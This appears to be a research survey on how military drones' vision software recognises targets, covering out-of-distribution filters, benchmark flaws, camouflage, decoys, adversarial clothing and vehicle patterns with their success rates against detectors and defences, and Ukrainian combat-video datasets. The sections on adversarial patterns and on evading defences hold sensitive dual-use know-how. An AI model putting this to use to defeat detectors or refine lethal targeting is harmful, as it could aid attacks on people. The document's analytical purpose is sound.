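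Training the model to give low scores to noise reduced its average score on noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes, and its average on house numbers to 26%. On CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs of other everyday things, the average stayed at 76%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a proof that adding one extra class solves the problem for extreme inputs. A tractor in a field has more in common with the CIFAR-100 photographs than with noise, and it is not extreme in this sense.

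Dhamija and colleagues extended the question to object detectors in 2020. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), Dhamija's group warned that detectors report unknown objects as known ones, "often with very high confidence". The group also proposed a test in which a detector has to find both known and unknown objects.

### Open-set recognition and its measures

Open-set recognition is classification that can answer "unknown". According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), it has two aims: to classify known objects correctly and to reject unknown ones. Most methods give each object a familiarity score and reject it if the score is below a threshold. Researchers use four main measures:

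- FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that the filter accepts as known when its threshold keeps 95% of the known ones.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known object has a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50%.
- Unknown recall is the share of all unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown.
- Open-set error is the share of all unknown objects that the detector reports as a known class.

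FPR95 and AUROC are calculated only from the boxes that the detector draws. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 unknown objects and its detector draws boxes around 400 of them. With an FPR95 of 50%, the filter accepts 200 of those 400. The open-set error is then 20%, or 200 of the 1,000 objects. The detector draws no boxes around the other 600, so FPR95 leaves them out.

### Ways to reject an unfamiliar object

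The simplest filter uses the detector's own confidence score, but it fails on the tractor, which scores 92.6%. The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. It is based on the logarithm of the softmax denominator. This logarithm is 4.1 for the tractor and 10.1 for the real truck, so a threshold of 7 would separate them.

Other filters use the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes for each box before naming a class. The developer records the average features of each known class and measures how far a new object's features are from the nearest average. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) describes a detector that labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The paper's distance-based filter, PLUM, gave the giraffe a familiarity score of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

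PLUM compares each box only with known objects of similar size, because small boxes tend to have unusual features whatever they contain. It also takes its features from before the layers built for the known classes, since those layers may discard whatever makes an unknown object different. PLUM needs no retraining and no second pass through the network, which would suit a small drone. However, Lee and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN and a transformer, not on a compact YOLO model.

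Developers can also train a model on stand-ins for unknown objects. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists noise, damaged images, mixtures of classes and unrelated datasets as common choices, but criticises them for not targeting the ambiguous cases where overconfidence is most likely. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2025), Wu, He and colleagues chose stand-ins that resemble the known classes and trained detectors to treat them as background. This reduced a YOLO model's false detections on unfamiliar images by 91% when the known classes came from driving scenes. The model then ignores an unfamiliar object instead of marking it as unknown, which is safer for an attack drone but less useful to an operator who wants to know what is there.

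Another method uses models such as CLIP, which are trained on pictures and their captions and measure how well an image matches a written name. The developer lists the names of the known classes and of other things, and the software calculates the known names' share of the total match score. If "tank", "truck" and "car" together score 6 and "tractor" and "harvester" together score 14, the known share is 30% and the software rejects the object. *RUNA* (2025), a CLIP-based filter for detectors, had an FPR95 of 10% to 31%, depending on the datasets.

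### Detector benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Montoya and colleagues grouped unknown objects by how much they resemble the classes the model was trained on. For a model trained on dogs, cats and horses, foxes and zebras are "near", and objects that don't closely resemble any class are "far". A third group, "farther", consists of images of unrelated things, used to test models trained on driving scenes. The table shows what happened to the unknown objects with YOLOv8 and two filters, one based on confidence and one on internal features. The last column gives the remainder.

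| Unknown objects | Filter | Reported as a known class | Marked as unknown | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Confidence | 32.3% | 11.0% | 56.7% |
| Near | Features | 24.9% | 18.8% | 56.3% |
| Far | Confidence | 18.7% | 5.7% | 75.6% |
| Far | Features | 11.4% | 12.7% | 75.9% |
| Farther | Confidence | 4.6% | 1.0% | 94.4% |
| Farther | Features | 0.1% | 4.8% | 95.1% |

The detector drew no box around most unknown objects, whichever filter it used. A better filter can only change the labels on the boxes the detector does draw, and even the feature filter accepted 57% of the near objects that had a box. Across several filters and two image collections, YOLOv8 reported 23% to 44% of near objects as a known class, compared with 10% to 23% of far ones.

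A filter that works with one detector may be useless with another. On near objects from the same collection, a distance filter had an FPR95 of 10.8% with RT-DETR and 95.9% with Faster R-CNN. The energy score had a lower FPR95 than plain confidence with Faster R-CNN (45.5% against 88.3%) but a higher one with YOLOv8 (95.2% against 64.0%). Drone makers therefore cannot rely on a filter's published figures without testing the filter on their own detector.

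PLUM achieved AUROCs of 91.5% to 97.5% on the older standard benchmark. Recall is much lower when the test also counts objects the detector overlooks. On COCO-Open, where annotators labelled every object, known or unknown, the best method in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found and marked 39.2% of the unknown objects.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

The standard benchmark is scored as if its "unknown" test images contained no known objects. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) states that the benchmark's developers checked the images by hand, but Wu and colleagues found that about 13% of the objects detected in them belonged to known classes. If a detector correctly found a car in one of these images, the detection was counted as a false alarm.

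The images of known classes have the opposite fault, because some contain unlabelled unknown objects such as camels and penguins. Suppose a developer sets the filter's threshold so that it rejects 50 of 1,000 boxes from these images. If 30 of the boxes hold camels and the filter rejects them all, those rejections count as errors, and only 20 known objects are rejected. The threshold then keeps 98% of the known objects instead of the intended 95%, so more unknown objects get through.

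Unlabelled objects in the training images cause another problem, because the detector learns to treat them as background. If many of those images contain unlabelled tractors, a test with tractors would overestimate how safely the model handles other farm machines it has never seen.

Both labelling faults that Wu and colleagues identified make filters look worse than they are, but other features of the benchmark make them look better than they are. Known and unknown objects come from different image collections, so a filter can score well by detecting differences in photographic style. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which one well-known method largely lost its advantage when both kinds of object came from the same collection. Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN had drawn no boxes in 59% of the images in one set of unknown objects, so its published scores were based on the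 other 41%.

### Look-alikes and odd objects

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test uses 655 pictures that annotators had put in one of these classes although the object belonged to none of them. For one strong image classifier, the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 filters achieved was 1.2% on a set of plants, 16.9% on NINCO, a set with carefully checked labels, and 65.0% on the 655 look-alikes. Because annotators had already mislabelled these pictures, they are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects. The test also uses whole scenes and leaves out the step of finding the object.

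Models that compare pictures with words did somewhat better, but their results depended heavily on which other names they were given. The best model wrongly accepted 69% of the look-alikes when those names came from a general dictionary, 51% when a language model had suggested them as close relatives of each known class, and only 6% when they were the look-alikes' correct names. The pictures contained enough information to tell the objects apart, but the developer had to know which look-alikes to expect. The model has 1.9 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as a nano detector, so a small drone could hardly run it on live video.

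A civilian truck is a look-alike of this kind for a military truck. Both have a cab, a load bed and wheels in the same places. A network trained to separate trucks from tanks and cars learns the features that trucks share, and learning their paint or load would help it little with that task. The network therefore represents the two vehicles with similar features, and a threshold strict enough to reject the civilian truck would also reject many military ones. At a distance, the few details that distinguish them may cover less than a pixel.

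Open-set recognition tests whether an object belongs to a trained class, not whether it is a lawful target. If the trained class is "truck", even a perfect open-set filter would accept a civilian truck. A developer who expects civilian trucks would do better to collect images of them and train the model to recognise them as a separate class than to rely on a filter to reject them.

### Aerial, military and radar tests

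According to *OS-W2S* (2025), open-set detection is less developed for aerial images than for ordinary photographs. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) points to the extra difficulties of large differences in object size, views from directly overhead and tightly packed objects. The high scores on everyday photographs may therefore overstate how well detectors would perform on drones.

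Published tests with military vehicles do not show how well a filter would reject civilian ones. Liezenga and colleagues put military and civilian vehicles in a single class. *Using Unlabeled Data for Increasing Low-Shot Classification Accuracy* (2020) used thermal images of people and of combat and civilian vehicles as its known classes. Its irrelevant images appear to have come from a collection of everyday photographs, which a model could reject merely because they were not thermal.

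Radar provides a closer comparison. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to name 40 types of civilian vehicle and tested it on images taken at an angle 45 degrees away from that of its training images. It was right 22.4% of the time. Shaya then added training images at the new angle for all but a few types. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen at that angle. If cameras behave similarly, adding footage of some vehicles could make a model worse at recognising the rest.

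Shaya also trained and tested the network on images with the vehicle blacked out. It still named 63% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the ground around each type. A filter based on such background features might accept an unfamiliar vehicle because it stands in a familiar place.

### What rejection costs in missed targets

Every filter also rejects some real targets. If a detector finds 80 of 100 military vehicles and the filter keeps 95% of those, 76 remain.

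Most of the known objects that the filter wrongly rejects can be distant ones, which have small boxes in the image. Lee and colleagues describe a simplified case with equal numbers of small and large boxes, where the small ones always appear less familiar. A single threshold that keeps 95% of known objects overall would reject about 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones. It would catch 76% of the small unknown objects and none of the large ones. With a separate threshold for each size, the filter would reject 5% of known objects and catch 64% of unknown ones in both groups.

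The 95% figure, like a confidence threshold, may not hold under domain shift, because a real tank in fog may also look unfamiliar. A radar study, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), found that a filter's rating of how unusual an image was did not reliably predict whether the classifier could name the object correctly. In blurry images from another radar study, *OSAD* (2024), an open-set detector marked a known type of aircraft as unknown and missed an unknown one, while ordinary detectors handled the blur better.

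## Tests of camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

Armies also cause recognition errors on purpose. Camouflage hides a real target so that a detector misses it, while a decoy imitates a target so that a detector reports something worthless as a target. An adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design computed to make a vision model miss or misclassify an object, even if a person would recognise the object at once. Tampering with a model's training images is a separate method that leaves the target unchanged. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations.

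### Camouflaged vehicles and people

Paint brings a vehicle's colours closer to those of its background. Branches and nets break up its outline and cover the wheels, tracks or gun barrel that help a neural network distinguish vehicle types. They also add leaves and shadows, which the network has learned to treat as background.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how camouflage affects the detection of real military vehicles in photographs. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 vehicle types without camouflage, then tested it on 303 pictures of seven of these types under branches, nets or multispectral covers, which work against infrared sensors as well as the eye. They also trained two other versions of the detector with a quarter of the training images made harder. For one version they laid black bars across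 these images, and for the other they used an image-editing model to add camouflage to the vehicles. The table shows AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Training images | No camouflage | Branches | Nets | Multispectral covers | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6% | 54.1% | 60.4% | 75.4% | 56.8% |
| With black bars | 87.5% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 62.6% |
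| With generated camouflage | 87.7% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 70.9% | 69.9% |

Camouflage lowered the score by 30 points, and training on generated camouflage recovered 13 of them without lowering the score on uncovered vehicles. Training with only black bars over the vehicles recovered six, so part of the benefit came simply from training on half-covered vehicles. Generated camouflage did not help with multispectral covers, probably because the image-editing model's training data contained few of them. After Stein and colleagues tuned that model on 14 image pairs and used more of its images in training, the score on these covers rose to 79.8%, but the score on all camouflage fell to 64.9%.

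The photographs are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicles clearly visible. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart, such as a Leopard 2 and an M1A2. A drone that only has to tell tanks from cars might lose less accuracy at this range, but at a distance it would see fewer uncovered details. The pictures of multispectral covers include only four vehicle types, so the comparison between kinds of camouflage is uneven.

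*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* describes a test in which a drone imaged camouflaged scale models among vegetation, on bare ground and near buildings. The drone carried a thermal camera, a camera that splits red and near-infrared light into 25 bands, and a camera that measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Polarisation can help distinguish smooth man-made surfaces from leaves. The models were about 26 to 39 pixels across in the polarisation camera's full image.

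With one camera, a small YOLO model found 52% of the vehicles in thermal images, 59% in multi-band images and 62% in polarisation images. A system combining all three cameras accepted a detection if it appeared in the results from two cameras or had a confidence score above 0.75 from one. It found 70% of the vehicles, with a precision of 90%, and missed the rest even though it had been trained on the same kinds of camouflaged model vehicle. In one scene the thermal detector missed a metal tank, because bare metal emits little infrared. In woodland, the multi-band detector reported tanks where there were none.

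Comparable figures for people in ordinary camouflage are harder to find. In Doull and colleagues' test in Tanzanian woodland, the software missed most people in colour images but found most of them in thermal ones, which gives a rough idea of how well vegetation hides people.

Russia has also changed the appearance of aircraft it could not easily hide. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says Russian forces put different coats of paint and tyres on their planes after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. She explains that a drone with machine vision might fail to recognise a plane that no longer matches the image loaded into the drone.

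That explanation is plausible, particularly for software that compares the camera picture with a few stored images, but Stepanenko gives no count of drones that missed an aircraft because of the tyres. A tyre on a wing covers part of the outline, much as a black bar does, so a developer could prepare a detector for it by adding pictures of aircraft with tyres to the training set.

### How adversarial patterns work

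Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. To compute an adversarial pattern, researchers keep the weights fixed and adjust the pattern until the network's score for "person" or "car" falls. They repeat this over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions so that the pattern doesn't depend on a single view. The finished pattern exploits features that the network relies on but that may mean little to a person.

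A busy print alone does not hide a person from a detector. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dressed simulated people in random patterns, and the detector's average precision was 88.5%. It fell to 0.03% when the clothes carried a pattern computed to evade detection.

An army seldom has a copy of the model on its opponent's drones, so it would have to design an adversarial pattern using a different model and hope that it also works on the opponent's. Similar models may be easy to obtain. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source computer vision models, though they also encrypt the software on their drones to make it harder to copy.

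### Patterned clothing

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns to hide people from drones. They restricted the colours to military shades such as jungle green and desert yellow so that the clothes would also be hard for people to spot. They made one pattern using Faster R-CNN and another using YOLOv8, then tested both digitally on eight detectors. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the detector missed the person.

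| Detector tested | Pattern made on Faster R-CNN | Pattern made on YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |

The first pattern carried over well to detectors with designs related to Faster R-CNN and less well to the YOLO family, which includes many compact models. The pattern made on YOLOv8 hid people from YOLOv9 only 14% of the time. Replacing a drone's detector with a newer one could therefore make a pattern less effective, although the first pattern still worked on YOLOv9 more than half the time.

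A success rate also includes people whom the detector would have missed in any clothing. This may account for some of the misses in the table, since even the least effective rival pattern in the same test had a success rate of 11% to 16% on YOLOv8 and 27% to 31% on SSD. A fair test would also film the same person on the same route in plain clothes and report the difference in miss rates.

Yan and colleagues also printed the first pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer outdoors from a drone. They ran five detectors on the video and report that the pattern stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed, but they give the success rates only in a chart. A test of one wearer in one set of clothes is too limited to show how well the pattern would work on other people or in other places.

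The training also covered only shallow camera angles, from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. A drone flying at 100 m looks down at 18 degrees on a person about 310 m away, and the angle steepens as it approaches. At 310 m, a standing person is only about five pixels tall in the 640-pixel camera's image, so the pattern would blur into one or two average colours. A diving drone would see the pattern's details only from steeper angles than the training covered.

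### Patterned vehicles

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, computed a pattern for a whole car. They tested it in simulation under six kinds of weather and light, including darkness and fog, at four distances from 5 to 20 m and ten camera angles from level to directly overhead. Each combination included images from all sides of the car, for a total of 4,320. They designed the pattern using YOLOv3 and none of the other detectors in the table. The scores are AP at an IoU of 0.5.

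| Detector | Plain car | Patterned car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 52.5% | 2.3% |
| YOLOX | 74.0% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1% | 2.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7% | 5.7% |
| Deformable DETR | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| PVT | 73.1% | 25.2% |
| GLIP | 93.9% | 67.5% |
| DINO | 89.9% | 74.2% |

The pattern nearly eliminated detection by five of the eight models, including four it was not made for. It was much less effective against GLIP and DINO, two large models with broader training. A small drone would struggle to run either on live video, but a computer on the ground could use one to check the drone's pictures while the radio link lasts.

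Lou and colleagues then printed the pattern on stickers for a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs. YOLOv3's AP fell from 91% to 30% in strong light, from 91% to 18% in normal light and from 92% to 36% in low light. They tested only YOLOv3 on these photographs, so the results do not show whether the printed pattern also works on unseen detectors.

Some patterns that do well in simulation do poorly once printed. GRAC, an earlier pattern in the same comparison, lowered YOLOv3's score to 15% in simulation, but only to 63% on the model car and 82% in low light. Printing changes colours, and real light and reflections differ from simulated ones. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) attributes a similar decline to simulated scenes that did not match the real ones. Its pattern still had success rates of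 66% to 73% across three groups of detectors when tested on a 1/18-scale model.

Physical tests also tend to use small objects at close range. The model car was photographed from 20 to 50 cm away, which corresponds to 5 to 12 m for a full-size car. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 12 m in less than half a second, so this test provides almost no evidence about the distances at which a drone searches for targets. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used real aerial photographs, but for its physical check projected them onto a whiteboard and placed an 18 cm printed car in the scene. One of its two kinds of pattern kept the detector's confidence below 0.22, but the other kept it only below 0.55, so the confidence might still exceed the threshold on a drone. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in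 Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise describes physical evaluation in its field as covering only limited scenarios.

These studies all used ordinary cameras. A thermal camera would probably record little of a printed pattern, so a drone carrying both types could still find a target that the pattern hides from the ordinary camera, provided its software does not require both cameras to detect it.

### Defences and attackers who know them

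Developers can train a detector on images that contain adversarial patterns or similar disturbances (adversarial training). They can also smooth or mask areas of suspiciously dense detail in each image before detection, or limit unusually strong signals inside the network.

Some defences work well against patterns made without knowledge of them. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combined adversarial training with a method that breaks an image down into coarse and fine detail. On videos of people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing designed to fool an undefended detector, the combination achieved "100% defense performance", with 192 test images per kind. The paper calls this type of attack weaker but more realistic, since a real attacker may not know the defence. For attackers who do know it, the paper ran only digital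 tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested such attackers with real clothes. They printed several sets, each designed to fool a different version of Faster R-CNN, and filmed two people turning in circles while wearing them. The last column of the table covers a single set designed to fool three versions at once: one with no defence, one with adversarial training and one that limits strong signals. The figures are the attacker's success rates, so a lower figure means a better defence.

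| Defence on the detector | Clothes made against no defence | Clothes made against adversarial training | Clothes made against three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| Smoothing sharp detail (LGS) | 28% | 79% | 83% |
| Filtering dense detail (IDBD) | 25% | 51% | 70% |
| Limiting strong signals (FNC) | 95% | 47% | 98% |

Six of the nine defences in the study failed 73% to 96% of the time even against clothes designed to fool an undefended detector. Adversarial training stopped almost all of those attacks, but failed about three times in four against clothes designed to defeat it. The set in the last column beat each of the nine defences at least 65% of the time, including seven that its designers had not used to compute the pattern. Keeping a defence secret may therefore offer limited protection if it resembles a published one.

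The clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera records less of the pattern. Against most defences, their success rate also fell with distance. The rate stayed above 20% at every distance tested, but those distances were only a few metres, so the results don't give a success rate against a drone at 100 m.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) warns that defences are also vulnerable to kinds of patterns they were not trained on, and that a shortage of shared test images slows progress. A drone developer should therefore test a defence both on the patterns it was built to stop and on new ones designed by people who have studied the defence.

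### Decoys

A decoy only has to match a real target in the details that a drone's camera can resolve. At 300 m, a tank covers only about 20 by 7 pixels of the 640-pixel camera's image, so an inflatable replica of the right size and colour may look the same. The drone gets a better view as it approaches, but this helps only if its software keeps classifying the object. Terminal guidance may follow whatever it has locked on to without classifying it again.

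Thermal cameras make vehicles harder to imitate. Thin plastic warms and cools faster than thick armour as air temperature and sunshine change, and an unheated replica has no warm engine. According to CSIS, the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D, a drone used in Ukraine, lets operators judge whether a vehicle has been active recently. Heated replicas are meant to defeat this check by imitating a warm engine. Software that rejected every cold vehicle would also miss real tanks that had been parked for a long time.

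Open-set recognition offers limited help against decoys because they are built to resemble a class the detector was trained on. In Montoya and colleagues' tests, YOLOv8 accepted unfamiliar objects more often when they resembled a known class. A good replica resembles a tank more closely than a zebra resembles a horse, so a detector may accept it even more often, but this is a guess.

Measurements of how often onboard vision mistakes decoys for real targets are hard to find. The drone test with three cameras comes closest, because its detectors had to label metal and plastic scale models of tanks and missile vehicles as separate classes. According to the three-camera paper, polarisation helps to separate metal targets from non-metallic decoys. But the paper reports only scores averaged over all five classes, not how often a detector labelled a plastic tank as metal. The detectors had also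 trained on the plastic models, so the test could not show how they would respond to a new decoy.

To measure how often a detector accepts decoys as real, testers would place real vehicles and unfamiliar decoys on the same ground and count how many of each it reports. Suppose an area contains 20 real tanks and 60 decoys. A detector that reports 80% of the tanks and 50% of the decoys produces 16 correct reports and 30 wrong ones, a precision of 35%. If retraining lowers those rates to 75% and 10%, the detector produces 15 correct reports and six wrong ones, and precision rises to 71%. The number of decoys matters as much as their quality. With 200 decoys, even the retrained detector would produce 20 wrong reports and only 15 correct ones.

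Combat experience is better evidence that decoys and tricks work on people than that they work on automated classifiers. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recounts making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench whose status was unclear. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to check. Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys, so has a commercial interest in their success, but describes the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, "not an observed result".

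Maurin would judge a decoy by whether the enemy spends more to attack it than it cost, and whether it gives its owner more freedom to act. The main example is Russia's unarmed decoy drones, which resemble armed drones on radar and cost less than $10,000 each, while Western interceptor missiles cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. These decoys work against air-defence radar, so they provide no evidence about whether decoys can fool cameras. The cost advantage would be much smaller for a replica tank that attracts cheap FPV drones, unless the replica survives several hits or draws drones away from real tanks.

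### Retraining and new deceptions

Maurin argues that a new decoy may work the first time a system encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known decoy as fake. Drone operators therefore have a reason to keep collecting pictures of the latest decoys and retraining their models, and their opponents have a reason to keep altering the decoys so that the models don't recognise them as fakes.

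In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated such a contest with adversarial patches, which are square patterns placed on part of a target. They computed patches against a YOLOv10 model, retrained the model on them, computed new patches against the retrained model, and continued for five rounds. They pasted the patches onto digital photographs of people, so the experiment did not test printed patterns or vehicles.

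Retraining helped against patches from earlier rounds and kept the score on ordinary photographs at 58% to 59%. But patches from later rounds were more effective on average than the first ones, and they also carried over better to other YOLO models. In one version of the experiment, a model trained only on the latest patches did worse against the previous round's patches than the model before it had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this. If decoys behave similarly, a developer who replaces old decoy pictures with new ones when retraining could make the old decoys effective again.

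Bayer and colleagues warn that retraining can also increase false alarms, because the model may treat the patch itself as a sign of a person if patches appear on too many people during training. They conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to protect a detector.

The faster a recognition model is retrained, the less time a new decoy or camouflage pattern can fool it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on new combat data to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but doesn't say how long retraining takes. For Zvook, a Ukrainian system that recognises drones and missiles by sound, collecting enough recordings of a new type takes about a week. Collecting pictures of a new decoy might take longer, because someone first has to confirm that the object is a decoy.

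The same CSIS report lists as a key finding that "AI-powered software also counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye". But its chapter on target recognition lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing challenges and says they confuse both algorithms and operators. The report draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers and gives no error rates for either claim. The experiments only partly support the key finding. Stein and colleagues' retraining recovered less than half of the performance lost to camouflage, and a Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. Testing the finding for decoys would require counting how many the software accepts as real before and after retraining, and how many real vehicles it rejects as a result.

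## Studies of training data: combat video and synthetic images

Developers need pictures of new decoys or camouflage to retrain a detector against them. The STORE comparison also concluded that developers still need military images. Armies at war record enormous amounts of drone video, but only a small part of it is useful for training, so researchers also produce artificial pictures of military vehicles.

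### How Ukraine collects and shares combat video

Most of Ukraine's training data comes from Delta, the battlefield management system that puts drone feeds, satellite images and reports from troops on one digital map. In *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, Averre (2026) describes how soldiers upload video of their strikes to Delta, where specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, check it. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on equipment. The defence ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January. Delta also receives live reconnaissance video. According to CSIS, several operators can watch one stream together and log each tank or destroyed vehicle they see.

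The team behind Delta also runs Avengers Labs, a platform for training recognition models. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the platform holds 5 million annotated frames. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its product's camera, resolution and flying height. Foreign partners also have access. Averre reports that 12 of 92 British applicants were successful, and that Denmark signed an agreement in November 2026. Mukhina (2026) explains in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that companies train their models inside the platform and cannot take the data away.

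More than 100 Ukrainian companies use a related facility, the Brave1 Dataroom, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, says the Dataroom focuses especially on Shahed-type attack drones. Russia is building a similar service. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says more than 40 organisations have joined.

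Closed platforms protect military secrets, but they also prevent independent researchers from counting what the images show or testing the models trained on them.

### Hours of footage and labelled examples

In June 2026 the American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence announced a much larger collection. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, says the footage has been added to a dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users.

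Hours of video are a poor measure of training data. At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours contain 54 billion frames. Labelling one frame for every ten seconds of video, at 30 seconds per frame, would take 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 750 people. Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames would make only 46 hours of continuous video.

Those frames come from many flights, which makes them more useful than 46 hours of video from a few drones would be. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying that Ukraine collected millions of annotated frames during "tens of thousands of combat flights". If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied about 100 frames on average. Frames from one flight often show the same vehicle in the same field and light, so a model learns little new from the hundredth.

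Near copies also make test results look more certain than they are. A test set of n frames, with m from each flight, is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames, where ρ is the correlation between results on frames from the same flight. Suppose a test set has 100 frames from each of 100 flights, with one vehicle in each frame, and ρ is 0.5. Its 10,000 frames are then equivalent to about 200 independent ones. If the model finds 80% of the vehicles, the margin of error is almost 6 percentage points either way. Treating all the frames as independent would give a margin of 0.8 points.

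If frames from one flight are in both the training and test sets, the test score partly reflects memorisation of the scene. The Avengers team avoids this by using a separate test collection that shares no content with the training data. CSIS reports that, for a given type of tank, the collection includes examples in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

Even in a large archive, a rare object appears on few flights. If a particular launcher appears on one flight in 10,000, an archive of 50,000 flights will show it about five times. Annotators could take hundreds of frames from those flights, but the frames would show the launcher in only about five settings.

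Recognition software for a narrow task needs less varied training data. DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall trained its interceptor drones' recognition software on more than 10,000 videos of real Shahed interceptions. SkyFall also practises against replicas but says it could never fly enough of them to train the system fully. Because each interception is a separate event, the videos are probably far more useful than 10,000 frames from a few flights. But most show similar aircraft in the air, so they would do little to help a drone tell vehicles apart on the ground.

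### Cheap cameras and uncertain labels

Much of the footage lacks detail. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS says in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that Ukraine's visual data comes from "mostly analog, cheap cameras". The common analogue standards have 480 or 576 visible lines, and radio interference adds streaks and speckles. Collecting more of this video gives a model more scenes but no finer detail. Some guidance modules also require a digital camera to replace the analogue one, so there may be a domain shift when a model trained on the old footage runs on a new drone.

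Labelling takes a lot of labour. According to CSIS, Ukraine's defence ministry had too few people to do it and relied on volunteers and private companies. The Avengers team wrote common standards for them, including on resolution and season. Annotators can use standards to decide whether a burnt-out tank still counts as a tank, but not to identify a blurred shape under a tree. Wrong labels distort testing as well as training. If 10% of the class labels on small targets in a test set are wrong, a model that names every target correctly will score only 90% on those targets.

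The team also developed models to help analysts with annotation. This saves time, but a model trained on the resulting labels can repeat the first model's omissions. If annotators mostly check the boxes that the software proposes, they may not label the vehicles it missed, and the new model will learn to treat those vehicles as background.

### What strike footage leaves out

A strike video usually shows a target that a person has already found. If an area contains 100 vehicles and pilots notice 70 of them, a model that finds 63 of those 70 has a recall of 90% on the pilots' footage. If it finds only 10 of the 30 that the pilots overlooked, its recall across all 100 is 73%. The points system probably adds to the bias, because a crew has more reason to upload footage of a hit than of a long search that found nothing.

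The same problem affects an official claim. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites the defence ministry as saying that systems trained on Avengers data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Calculating that share requires knowing how many targets both the software and the human observers missed, and the report gives no method for counting them.

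Reconnaissance video is less selective, but CSIS reports that Delta's software gives low priority to feeds showing fairly empty fields. Developers need footage of such fields to measure false alarms, because a detector's measured precision is higher when targets are common in the test video.

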